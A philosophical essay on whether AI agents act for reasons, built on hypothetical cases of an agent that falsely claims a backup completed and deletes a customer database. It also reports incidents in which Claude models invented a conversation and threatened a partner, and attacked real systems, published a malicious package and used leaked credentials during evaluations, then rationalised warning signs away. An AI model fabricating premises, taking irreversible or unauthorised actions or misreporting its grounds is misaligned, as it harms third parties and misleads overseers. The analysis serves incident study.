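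Leonard Dung treats acting for reasons as one of several dimensions of agency, along with goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and others. A system can rank high on one dimension and low on another. For example, a coding agent might pursue a goal through hundreds of steps but be poor at giving up a plan when the consideration behind it turns out to be false. So the fact that engineers call a system an agent doesn't settle whether it acts for reasons.

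Sandis says the question matters because machines may come to make important decisions for us, and we will want them to do so for reasons. It also matters in practice because, if a system acts in the light of a consideration, people can change what it does by showing that the consideration is false. But if the sentence it gives as its reason has no effect on what it does, correcting that sentence will not change the system's behavior.

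### What mindless reasons need beyond non-psychologism

Non-psychologism is a view about what reasons are, whereas the claim that a system without a mind can have reasons is about what an agent needs in order to have one. Dancy thinks the woman's belief about the train is no part of her reason, but he still counts it as an enabling condition. Anyone who wants to attribute reasons to a system without beliefs must therefore identify a different enabling condition.

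The idea that a system without a mind can have motivating reasons doesn't depend on non-psychologism. Silver takes no position on what motivating reasons are. If they are propositions, he says, a group and a person can have the same reasons and differ only in what represents those reasons and moves them to act. If human reasons are mental states, a group's reasons are non-mental states that play the same role. A defender of Davidson could therefore also accept that systems without minds can have reasons, but would have to say that reasons are internal states that happen to be mental in human beings.

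Whatever replaces belief in such a system must have the same content as the consideration the system acts on, and it must affect what the system does because of that content. Baum and colleagues' account requires roughly this much. If Silver is right about termites, the system must also represent how its behaviour bears on its goals. Finally, the replacement must be capable of being false, because otherwise nothing in the system could correspond to the woman's mistake about the timetable.

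It is harder than it looks for a system to have false premises of its own. Baum and colleagues allow "merely apparent facts" to be motivating reasons, so they agree with the propositionalists about error. But suppose someone holds a candle under a thermostat and the heating goes off in a cold room. We could describe the thermostat as having false information about the room, or as responding correctly to the temperature at its sensor. The first description is natural because the designer meant the thermostat to measure the room, but its standard of correctness then comes from the designer. To have false premises of its own, a system would need states that are wrong when they don't match the world, whatever anyone else uses them for. Hofweber and colleagues required much the same when they said that the standard for a belief is truth.

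The replacement now looks very much like a belief, because it has content, is mistaken if that content is false, and guides action towards a goal. On a dispositional or interpretationist account, a system with enough states like this has beliefs, and most representationalists would probably agree. An agent that met all these conditions would have reasons, but it wouldn't be a clear example of something without a mind. If the system's states meet only some of the conditions, as the scoring rule's do, Graff's objection fully applies.

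The idea of mindless reasons is therefore most useful to people who think that belief requires something further, such as consciousness. They can say that an unconscious agent acts in the light of a premise without believing it. In his note on robots, Silver grants that his revised theory has no advantage over the original if representing reasons already amounts to having a mind, but he points out that people who reject functionalism about the mind may deny that representing reasons is enough.

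Human beings are a partial precedent, since they sometimes act on premises they don't believe, as Hyman does when he assumes that his absent student was ill. But Hyman also has beliefs about how likely the assumption is and what would happen if it were false, and he can use them to decide whether it is safe to act on. A system with assumptions but no beliefs would need some other way to tell which assumptions were safe to act on.

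## What each view says about the five backup cases

Suppose the agent on the company's server has whatever a given view of reasons requires, whether that is a belief and a desire or some other internal state that plays the same role. In all five backup cases, it writes "last night's backup completed" and deletes an old copy of the customer database. It has read a correct log in case A and an incorrect one in B. In C, D and E, it has read no log and makes the claim up. The claim is true in D but false in C and E, and in E there is also an internal sign of doubt.

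Suppose also that in cases A to D the agent takes its claim to be true, and that it would have kept the copy if it had taken the backup to have failed.

### What the claim about the backup contributes

The user wants disk space, and deleting the copy will free some. This favours deleting it. The claim that last night's backup completed instead removes an objection, since deleting the copy would be a bad idea if the company had no newer one. The agent's full reason has at least two parts, like the reason for vacuuming at dawn: the copy takes up space, which is true in all five cases, and last night's backup completed.

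For a factualist, then, the mistaken agent acts for a reason even in case B, because the copy takes up space, whereas Othello had no reason. But the factualist must deny that the backup's completion was part of the agent's reason.

On Davidson's account, a desire to free space and a belief that deleting this copy would free some could make up a primary reason without any belief about the backup. But an agent that would have kept the copy after a failed backup wants to free space without leaving the company unprotected, and it believes that deleting this copy would do that. Its belief about the backup supports that belief, as the woman's belief about the train supports her belief that leaving now will get her home.

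The verdicts that follow are about the part of the agent's reason that concerns the backup.

### Cases A to D

In case A, the agent has a reason for the deletion on every view. Davidson and Smith say the reason is the agent's desire and belief, which explain the deletion by causing it. Factualists say it is the fact that the backup completed, and propositionalists say it is the proposition that the backup completed, which is true. Hornsby would say that the agent deleted the copy because it knew that the backup had completed, and therefore because the backup had completed.

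Her verdict on A depends on whether the logging program was working that night. If the program writes "success" whatever happens, the agent doesn't know that the backup completed, just as someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time. A is a case of knowledge only if the program was working, so that a failed backup would have produced a different entry. Case B then involves two faults, one in the backup and one in the log. The agent can't tell from the entry whether the program works. Psychologists and propositionalists give the same verdict on A whether or not it does.

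According to psychologism, the agent's reason in case B is the same as in A, because it has the same desire and belief. Propositionalists also say the reason is the same, because the agent acts on the same proposition, though the proposition is now false. Alvarez would call the supposed completion of the backup an apparent reason, and would explain the deletion by the fact that the agent believed the backup had completed. Hornsby would say that the agent acted because it merely believed this, but that it still had a reason.

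In case B, factualists can also say that the agent's reason was the fact that the log recorded success. Comesaña and McGrath argued that Bernie doesn't act on evidence of this sort, since he is thinking about the gin and not about the slice of lemon. That is hard to check in a person, but with an AI agent, a researcher could change the log entry to "failed", leave the agent's later sentence unchanged, and rerun the model from that point. If the agent now kept the copy, it would still be responding to the log, and if it deleted the copy, it would be relying on its own sentence.

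This option is not available in case C, because there is no log entry to act on. The nearest relevant fact is that the agent wrote the sentence. An agent that took this fact to favour deletion would resemble Hyman's man who goes to the doctor because of his own conviction, but nothing in the case suggests that the agent took it that way. Otherwise each view's verdict on C is the same as on B.

The views can treat B and C alike as regards the agent's reason for deleting the copy without treating them as equally good. An engineer would see two different failures, and would repair the log in B but change the agent in C. The views can capture this difference by looking at the agent's reason for believing that the backup had completed. In B, its reason was that the log recorded success, which even a factualist can accept because it is a fact. In C, it had no reason for the belief. Alvarez's account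 of rationality also separates the two cases, because it counts acting on an apparent reason as rational only if the agent formed its belief rationally.

Case D is more awkward for factualists. If acting on a fact requires only that it is a fact and that the agent believes it, the agent in D acts on the fact that the backup completed, just as in A. This is hard to accept, because in case C, where the backup has failed, the agent makes the same claim and deletes the copy.

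Hornsby and Hyman avoid this result, since the agent in D doesn't know that the backup completed. Locke rejects their knowledge requirement but would agree with them about D, because the completed backup doesn't explain why the agent claimed that it had completed. D is therefore a much easier case than the case of the skater whose mother really had inspected the ice.

A factualist who adds either condition still has to say what moved the agent. It wasn't an apparent reason in Alvarez's sense, because those are false. The natural response is to widen the term to cover anything an agent treats as a reason without being guided by the corresponding fact, whether it is false or true by luck. But then a merely apparent reason is not always a fake like the forged Chagall. D is like a case where the painting is a real Chagall but the buyer had no grounds for thinking so.

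Psychologists and propositionalists hold that the agent's reason is the same in D as in A. They can draw on Locke or Mantel to say that only the agent in A was suitably connected to the backup, but on their views this is a difference in the agent's relation to the world, not in its reason.

### Case E

We can't tell what any view implies about case E until we know what the agent takes to be true. If, despite the internal signal, it takes the backup to have completed, E is another instance of C.

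If the agent takes the question to be open, it might have adopted the claim as a working assumption, as Hyman does about his absent student. A psychologist about reasons then has to find another belief that moved the agent, such as the belief that backups usually complete. Propositionalists usually require the agent to take the proposition to be true, so the claim isn't its reason unless assuming it is enough. Alvarez couldn't call the claim an apparent reason, because the agent doesn't take it to be a fact. Neither half of Hornsby's disjunction applies.

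Or perhaps the agent would have deleted the copy whatever it had written about the backup. In that case, its only reason was that the copy took up space, and what it wrote about the backup was a pretext. The copy did take up space, so the usual disagreement about error doesn't arise.

On either reading, the agent's main fault is going ahead without settling whether there was a backup, rather than being wrong about it.

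The table lists the agent's reason concerning the backup, according to each view. The bottom row gives the explanation of the deletion in cases A to D.

| Case | Psychologism | Factualism | Propositionalism | Hornsby's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct log | The belief that the backup completed, with a desire to free space safely | The fact that the backup completed | The true proposition that it completed | The fact that it completed, which the agent knows |
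| B: incorrect log | The same belief and desire | None, only an apparent reason | The same proposition, which is false | What the agent merely believes |
| C: made up, false | The same belief and desire | None, only an apparent reason | The same proposition, which is false | What the agent merely believes |
| D: made up, true | The same belief and desire | The fact that it completed, but not if acting on a fact requires knowing it | The true proposition that it completed | What the agent merely believes |
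| E: made up, false, with an internal sign of doubt | As in C if the agent believes the claim; otherwise some other belief | As in C if the agent believes the claim; otherwise not even an apparent reason | As in C if the agent believes the claim; otherwise not this proposition, unless assuming it is enough | As in C if the agent believes the claim; otherwise neither half applies |
| What explains the deletion | The belief and desire | In A, the fact or the agent's belief in it; in B and C, the fact that the agent had the belief; in D, the same, if acting on a fact requires knowing it | That the agent acted for this reason, or that it believed the proposition | Its knowledge in A; its mere belief in B, C and D |

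### Without the assumption about the agent's states

If the agent has no beliefs or desires, and nothing that functions like them, it has no motivating reasons on any of these views. Hornsby's account seems the most demanding, because it requires the agent to have knowledge in case A. Hyman's version might require less, since he treats knowledge as an ability to use facts as reasons and not as a kind of belief. But then we would have to know whether the agent can act for reasons before we could say that it knows anything.

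The negative verdicts survive. In B and C there was no completed backup for anything to act on, whatever the agent is.

The contrast between A and D also remains, though not as a contrast between reasons. As long as the log works, a ten-line script that deletes the copy only if the log entry is "success" depends on the state of the backup, unlike a script that always deletes the copy. Neither script has reasons, but an engineer has good grounds to prefer the first. B and C likewise differ in where the sentence came from, which the record of the run shows.

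Much of the propositionalist column also holds on the functional account that Baum and colleagues defend. The agent's reason in A to D would be the information, correct or not, that the backup completed, provided that this information played the right part in producing the deletion. That condition matters for all the views, and it may not be met even when the agent has beliefs.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the simulated internet

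One well-known incident looks very much like case C. In 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office as part of Project Vend. The model invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed out that no such person existed, the model threatened to find other "options for restocking services". The threat may have depended on the invented conversation, or it may have been a reaction to being contradicted. Anthropic describes no experiment that would separate these explanations, and writes that it doesn't understand what triggered the wider episode, in which the model later claimed that it would deliver products in person.

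Anthropic has investigated a 2026 incident much more thoroughly. It was testing Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise that required the model to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model connected. The model found a document indicating that one of the target's users would regularly install a certain software package. Nobody had registered that package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, so the model published a malicious package there under that name. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

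While doing this, the model kept writing that the internet it was using was simulated. Like the claim about the backup, this premise removed an objection. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay".

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained the attack by the model's false belief that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. A defender of any of the four views would explain case B the same way. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concedes that the company shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

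As in case B, the premise originally came from a mistaken source that the model had been given, so the model didn't hallucinate it. But the log in case B contains no sign of trouble, whereas here the signs accumulated. The model could recognise these signs but rarely did so during the attack. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output on its own, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions, and in 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation.

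The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the model as acting "on a false premise it defended against contrary evidence". This is accurate about what the model wrote, but whether it acted on that premise is harder to establish. Anthropic's researchers edited the output in front of the model and reran it from a point just before it committed to the upload. When they added signs of a real network, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the upload stayed at about 45%. When they added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

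If the upload had depended on the model assuming that the internet was simulated, we would expect it to become rarer as the model wrote more often that the target might be real. Instead, it stopped only when there was no room left to doubt that the target was real. Perhaps the attack depended only on the weaker premise that the internet might be simulated. This isn't certain, because a model that writes "might be real" could still consider a simulation more likely. The reruns also covered only five turns, with the earlier steps of the run already in the text.

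What a factualist should say depends on which premise the model acted on. "The internet is simulated" is false, so it could only be an apparent reason. "The internet might be simulated" was arguably true, given what the prompt stated. In that case the model acted on a fact, but one that fell far short of justifying the attack. Turri's distinction between a bad reason and no reason made little difference in Othello's case, but it matters here because the two need different corrections. A model with a false premise needs the truth about its situation, whereas one that treats a bare possibility as permission would do so again in the next ambiguous situation, even if it understood this one accurately.

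The answer may also differ between stages of the run. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to the upload, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, it almost never did. If these answers reflect what the model took to be true, its decision was closer to case E and its execution closer to case C, with a false premise it no longer questioned. But the answers may not reflect what it took to be true, since they were affected by the wording of the question. Acknowledgements also jumped back to about 40% after the software condensed the earlier text for a second time.

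Evidence from inside the model is weaker still. A tool that describes a model's internal activity in words indicated that the internet was real during 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the written reasoning mentioned a simulation, but its descriptions are sometimes false. Anthropic regards this evidence as inconclusive on its own, so it can't show that the model knew the internet was real when its reasoning suggested otherwise.

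Two other models in the same investigation respond more clearly to their premises. One was an internal research model that had broken into outside systems and, in the original run, stopped when it recognised a real company. Researchers reran that moment with different openings to the model's reasoning. It backed off every time when the opening was a statement that the situation was real, never when it was a statement that the internet was simulated, and in 14% of reruns when it was neutral. This is close to the test for the agent with the duplicate files, and it shows that a sentence in a model's own reasoning can control what the model does next.

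The other, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It wrote that the company was real but still took it to be part of the exercise. Adding a record that showed a business several years old barely changed how often it acted against the company's systems (69% of reruns before, 67% after). A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. The attack therefore depended on the premise that the model had permission. If the model believed that premise, the verdicts on case B apply to it with little adjustment.

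That last condition is still a problem. When asked whether it had authorisation, Opus 4.7 said yes in 75% of samples. When then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. On a dispositional account, a premise that the model abandons after one obvious question is a poor candidate for a belief, even though it had guided an attack until then.

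### Whether the views disagree about anything but a word

None of these experiments could favour one view of reasons over another, because all the views predict the same deletions. Once we know what an agent took to be true, whether it knew it, and whether the action depended on it, each column of the table follows from that view's definitions. A critic could therefore object that the dispute is only about what to call a "reason".

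The charge is largely right about factualists and propositionalists in cases B and C. Without using the word "reason", both can agree that the agent took the backup to have completed, that it hadn't, that a completed backup would have removed the objection to deleting the copy, and that the agent deleted the copy because of what it took to be so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not object to some philosophers calling a false proposition that moves someone a "motivating reason" while others call it an "apparent reason". It suggests that the substantial question is whether we have a single notion of a reason and, if so, which feature is central to it. Nothing false can be a reason if reasons must be able to settle what someone ought to do, or to explain things of all sorts, but false propositions qualify if reasons are premises of reasoning. An investigator needs the first notion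 to judge whether the deletion was right and the second to reconstruct how the agent came to delete the copy, and it isn't obvious that one word has to cover both.

The disagreement about case A goes deeper. The agents in A and B can receive identical text, so the model can carry out the same computation in both. A psychologist will say that the deletion then has the same explanation in both cases, and that the working log in A only explains how the agent came to have a true belief. Hornsby can accept that the computation is the same. She claims that in A the completed backup is itself part of why the agent deleted the copy, and that we understand the explanation of B by its relation to this one. Both sides could state their positions without using the word "reason". But they agree on what would have happened if the backup had failed and the log had worked, so they disagree about which explanation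 is basic, and no test on the agent will settle that.

The disagreement Cunningham finds about rationality has more practical content. It concerns whether rationality demands coherence among one's mental states or a response to what those states are about. Anthropic's questions to Mythos 5 show how an agent could meet one demand without meeting the other. The model first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding at all, given that chance, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2% and carried on. Researchers challenged it the same way after other admissions that its actions might do real harm. In 56% of those cases, the model retreated to certainty that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or limit its actions.

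If rationality requires only coherence, lowering the estimate resolved the conflict about as well as stopping would have. If it requires responding to what the estimate was about, lowering it was a failure, because the model had gained no new evidence about the target. Someone who favours coherence can add a rule against revising an estimate without new evidence, but they then have to say whether that evidence consists of the agent's own states or of facts about the target, which repeats the original dispute for reasons for belief.

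## Saying "because p" or "because I believed p"

Suppose an engineer asks the agent in case C why it deleted the copy of the customer database. It could answer "because last night's backup completed" or "because I believed last night's backup had completed". The backup failed, so the first answer commits the agent to a false claim, and an engineer who trusts it won't look for a failed backup. The second answer can still be true, and it gives the engineer a hint that something went wrong.

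### When people say "she thought"

The psychologist Bertram Malle calls phrases like "she thought" mental state markers. In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007), Malle, Knobe and Nelson give the example of a woman who goes to an Italian café "because she thinks they have the best cappuccino" or just "because they have the best cappuccino". In their view, both explanations express the same hypothesis about why she went. Speakers who leave out the marker show that they agree with her about the coffee, and those who include it distance themselves from her opinion.

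They predicted that people would use fewer markers when explaining their own actions than when explaining someone else's. A woman who turns on the sprinkler is thinking about the dry plants, not about her belief that they are dry. An observer has to work out what she believed, so is more likely to say "she thought the plants were dry".

In one study, 139 students recalled when they had most recently tried to explain their own behaviour and someone else's, and wrote down both explanations. When they gave a belief as the reason for an action, they marked it as a belief about 17% of the time for their own actions and about 70% of the time for other people's. The difference is large, at 1.2 standard deviations, but this comparison used only 34 behaviours. The averages in the other five studies differ in the same direction, mostly by less.

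People say "because I thought" when they want to distance themselves from a past belief, as in "I only locked the door because I thought you had already left." This makes the phrase useful as an excuse. A listener will probably assume that the speaker had some grounds for the belief. That would be true of the agent in case B, which had read a log, but not of the agent in case C.

Some markers also commit the speaker to the fact. "Because I knew the backup had completed" mentions a mental state, but it can't be true if the backup failed.

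Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, provide evidence that the word "thinks" itself suggests a mistake. They used data from 613 people who each read a short story in which a character puts an object in one place and someone else moves it, either in front of him or while he is away. Participants completed a sentence like "John thinks the book is in the ..." or "John looks for the book in the ...". They were more likely to name the old location when the sentence contained "thinks", even after the researchers allowed for whether the character had seen the move. On average, 41 open-weight language models (ones anyone can download) had the same bias, and the size of the human effect was in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that people may learn this association from how others use the word.

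It is only a suggestion, though, because "I thought the backup had completed, and it had" makes sense. An engineer who needs to know whether the backup failed shouldn't have to infer it from the word "thought".

### Explaining what robots do

In 2019, Maartje de Graaf and Malle extended this work to robots in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, cite it as evidence that people spontaneously explain robots' behaviour with the same tools they use for human behaviour. These include choosing whether to give reasons or mere causes, and whether to mark a belief with a phrase such as "it believed". De Graaf and Malle have also proposed that robots should explain their own actions in terms of beliefs and desires, because people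 find such explanations easiest to understand.

This ease is a problem if listeners attribute more to the machine than it has. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which someone tries to deceive a robot by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot is looking away. Of these people, 19% explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf doubt that robots have such beliefs about people's minds. Participants who attributed this belief were also less willing to accept offers from the robot that they considered unfair.

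An engineer who says "it thought the backup had completed" may not mean it literally. Datteri (2025) discusses the view that someone taking what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance can ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot without thinking that they really exist. So people's use of belief markers for robots doesn't show that they think robots have minds, let alone that robots do have them.

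### What speech habits can show about reasons

Malle's studies confirm that people often explain their actions without mentioning their beliefs, and his explanation of this habit fits what Alvarez and Dancy say about deliberation. Freitag accepts that too but still concludes that reasons are beliefs.

Whether someone says "because p" or "because she believed p" is poor evidence for either side, because the choice depends on who is speaking. The woman with the sprinkler says "because the plants were dry", and her neighbour says "because she thought they were dry". If the wording showed what kind of thing her reason was, her reason would be a fact when she explained her action and a mental state when her neighbour explained it, but what kind of thing it is can't depend on who describes it.

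Malle and colleagues assume that the two forms mean the same, and their studies don't test this. The coders counted "because he broke the window" as an unmarked belief whenever they judged that the agent had acted on it. Hornsby would say that this sentence, when true, gives an explanation that "because she thought he broke the window" leaves out. Malle and colleagues also define reasons as the contents of mental states, which is close to propositionalism, but this too is an assumption and not a finding.

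Speech habits are more useful for finding out what a sentence commits a speaker to. For example, they bear on whether Unger's sentence, "his reason was that the store was going to close", can be true if the store wasn't going to close. But the tendency to add "he thought" when he was wrong doesn't settle the matter, because we would expect people to add it whether the sentence without it were false or true but misleading.

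### Whether language models keep belief and fact apart

These distinctions matter if a language model writes the account of what went wrong or reads it later. In November 2025, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues published a test in *Nature Machine Intelligence* of whether models can handle them. They built 13,000 questions from 1,000 sentences, half of them true and half altered to be false. In one task, a user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it, as in "I believe that humans only use 10% of their brains. Do I believe that?" The right answer is yes, whether or not the claim about brains is true.

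The 24 models tested often corrected the user's claim instead. In *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, Dolan (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave the right answer for 98.2% of true beliefs but only 64.4% of false ones. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models did much better when the false belief belonged to someone else, such as "Mary". The newer ones averaged about 95% accuracy in those cases, compared with 62.6% when the user said "I". Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) defines "newer" as GPT-4o, from May 2024, and anything released after it, so by late 2026 even these models are old. Dolan adds that the models rarely noticed the contradiction when someone claimed to know something false.

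A retest from August 2026 suggests that the problem persists in at least some models but has a simple cause. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave the first-person task to ten open-weight models, including some from the Qwen 3.5 series. With "I believe", accuracy averaged 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and reversed with "I seriously doubt", with accuracy 14 points higher for false claims.

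When the models reasoned in writing before they answered, they often checked whether the claim was true without being asked to. On false claims, the answers that followed such a check were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". So the models can mostly tell what the user believes, but they tend to answer whether the claim is true instead. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models, which may behave differently.

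Both studies concern beliefs that users state, and neither tested whether a model can report its own earlier mistakes. But they suggest that an investigator who asks a model for help with an incident should ask separately what the agent took to be true and whether it was true. If one question covers both, the model may give one answer in place of the other.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on the kind of sentence Moore found paradoxical. For example, Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Both halves could be true, but by asserting that the gate is closed, she represents herself as believing it. With one exception (Haiku when it reasoned before answering), the 12 models ranked such sentences as people do, between ordinary sentences and contradictions. Acceptance of the sentence rose if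 Robin was only reading its first half aloud from a worksheet, by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't.

The models therefore respond to the difference between vouching for a claim and passing it on. In further tests, though, Zheng and colleagues found that the models didn't reach their judgements by working out what a speaker would have to believe. They seemed to be recalling a rule about Moore's paradox, which several mentioned by name. A model can recall that rule and still write "last night's backup completed" without being in any state that would count as believing it.

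The wording of a report can also affect an agent that reads it later. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, presented 18 fairly small models with false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 kinds of wording. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" was among the kinds least likely to make a model accept the claim, and "Remember that London is the capital of France" was among the most likely. This favours writing "the agent believed the backup had completed" over "the backup had completed" in files that other agents will use. But Du and colleagues chose facts that models could have learned in training. A later agent can't check a claim about last night's backup against such knowledge, so it is safest to write that the backup failed.

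### What a report on case C should contain

To prevent another deletion like the one in case C, engineers need to know what the premise was, where it came from, that it was false, and what state or process led the agent to act on it. Neither of the agent's possible answers includes all of this.

| What the engineers need | "Because the backup completed" | "Because I believed the backup had completed" |
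|---|---|---|
| The premise | Given | Given |
| Its source | Missing | Missing |
| Its falsity | Denied | Hinted at |
| The state or process that carried it | Missing | Named as a belief, perhaps wrongly |

Malle's theory explains why both answers leave out the source. When people give their reasons, they report what they considered. Malle and colleagues distinguish this from the causal history of those reasons, the background factors that the person needn't have thought about, as when we say that Kim didn't vote because she is lazy. The most important fact about case C, that the agent never opened the log, belongs to the causal history, so an agent that reported its reason perfectly would still omit that fact.

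Engineers can't tell from the wording where the premise came from either. As *Truth for Believable AI* points out, a claim the user supplied earlier reads just like one the model learned in training. Engineers have to search the record of the run for anything that could have supported the claim, and in case C they would find nothing.

"I believed" does better than the unmarked answer on the last row, but it commits the speaker to a claim about the agent that may be false. The agent may have been guessing, or the sentence may have had no effect on the deletion. Anthropic's July account of the Mythos 5 attack had the same weakness.

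A short report on case C could avoid these problems. Here is one, with invented results:

> The agent wrote "last night's backup completed" and then deleted the older copy of the customer database. The backup had failed. The agent had not opened the backup log, and nothing else in its input mentioned last night's backup. We reran the agent 20 times from just after it wrote the sentence, and it deleted the copy every time. When we changed the sentence to "last night's backup failed", it kept the copy in 19 of 20 runs. When we reworded the sentence without changing its meaning, it deleted the copy in all 20.

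This report doesn't use the words "reason" or "believed", so a factualist and a defender of psychologism could both accept it. It is close to the functional account that Baum and colleagues gave of the hiring program, because it identifies information that helped determine what the agent did. If the engineers also had a probe, as in case E, they could add what the probe indicated and how often it is wrong, but they shouldn't restate its result as "the agent knew the backup was unconfirmed".

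Each part of the report leads to a different repair. The backup failed, so someone has to make a new one at once. The agent never opened the log, so its developers should make it do so before it deletes anything. The reruns indicate whether correcting the agent's premises would be enough. If the agent would have deleted the copy no matter what the sentence was, correcting the premise would not have saved the data, and the developers would have to restrict what the agent can delete.

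### Mistaken premises and blame

A mistaken premise often excuses a person. Suppose two technicians each delete the last good copy of a database. One had read a log that wrongly recorded the backup as complete, and the other hadn't checked. Both can truthfully say "I believed the backup had completed", but only the first has much of an excuse. Her excuse depends on how she formed the belief, which isn't part of that statement.

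Excuses of this kind apply to someone who can be asked to justify what she did and expected to do better. If an AI agent isn't answerable in this way, its mistake neither excuses it nor counts against it, and any blame has to fall on people. The agent can produce the words of a confession, as the PocketOS agent did, but they won't affect the next session unless the software stores them.

The law already has ways of doing this. Courts infer intent from conduct, attribute it to corporations, and use it to decide who is responsible. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been just a report of what was in someone's mind. US statutes on electronic contracts, for example, allow software to form a contract that no human has reviewed, and the decision to use the software supplies the intent. Gervais and Nay propose treating AI systems as agents without legal personality,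 whose conduct the law attributes to identifiable people or companies.

On this approach, the company in case C couldn't escape responsibility by pointing out that nobody there meant to delete its customers' data. But holding the company responsible doesn't identify who was at fault. That depends on the premises the people were acting on. Whoever gave the agent permission to delete files presumably assumed that it would check for a backup first. If she had seen it invent such checks before and still gave it access to the only copies, she was reckless. If she had tested it carefully and it had always read the log, her own mistaken premise may excuse her.

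In case C, the developers of the software around the model were best placed to check, because they could have blocked the deletion unless the log recorded success. The user who asked for more disk space was badly placed to do so, because the agent's final message would have looked the same if the backup had completed.

Blocking the deletion would not have helped in case B, where the log itself was wrong. The fault in that case lies with whoever maintained the backups and could have found the problem by trying to restore one. In case D the backup had completed, so no data was lost and probably nobody would complain. But the agent and its developers made the same mistakes as in case C, and the company has just as much reason to write a report.
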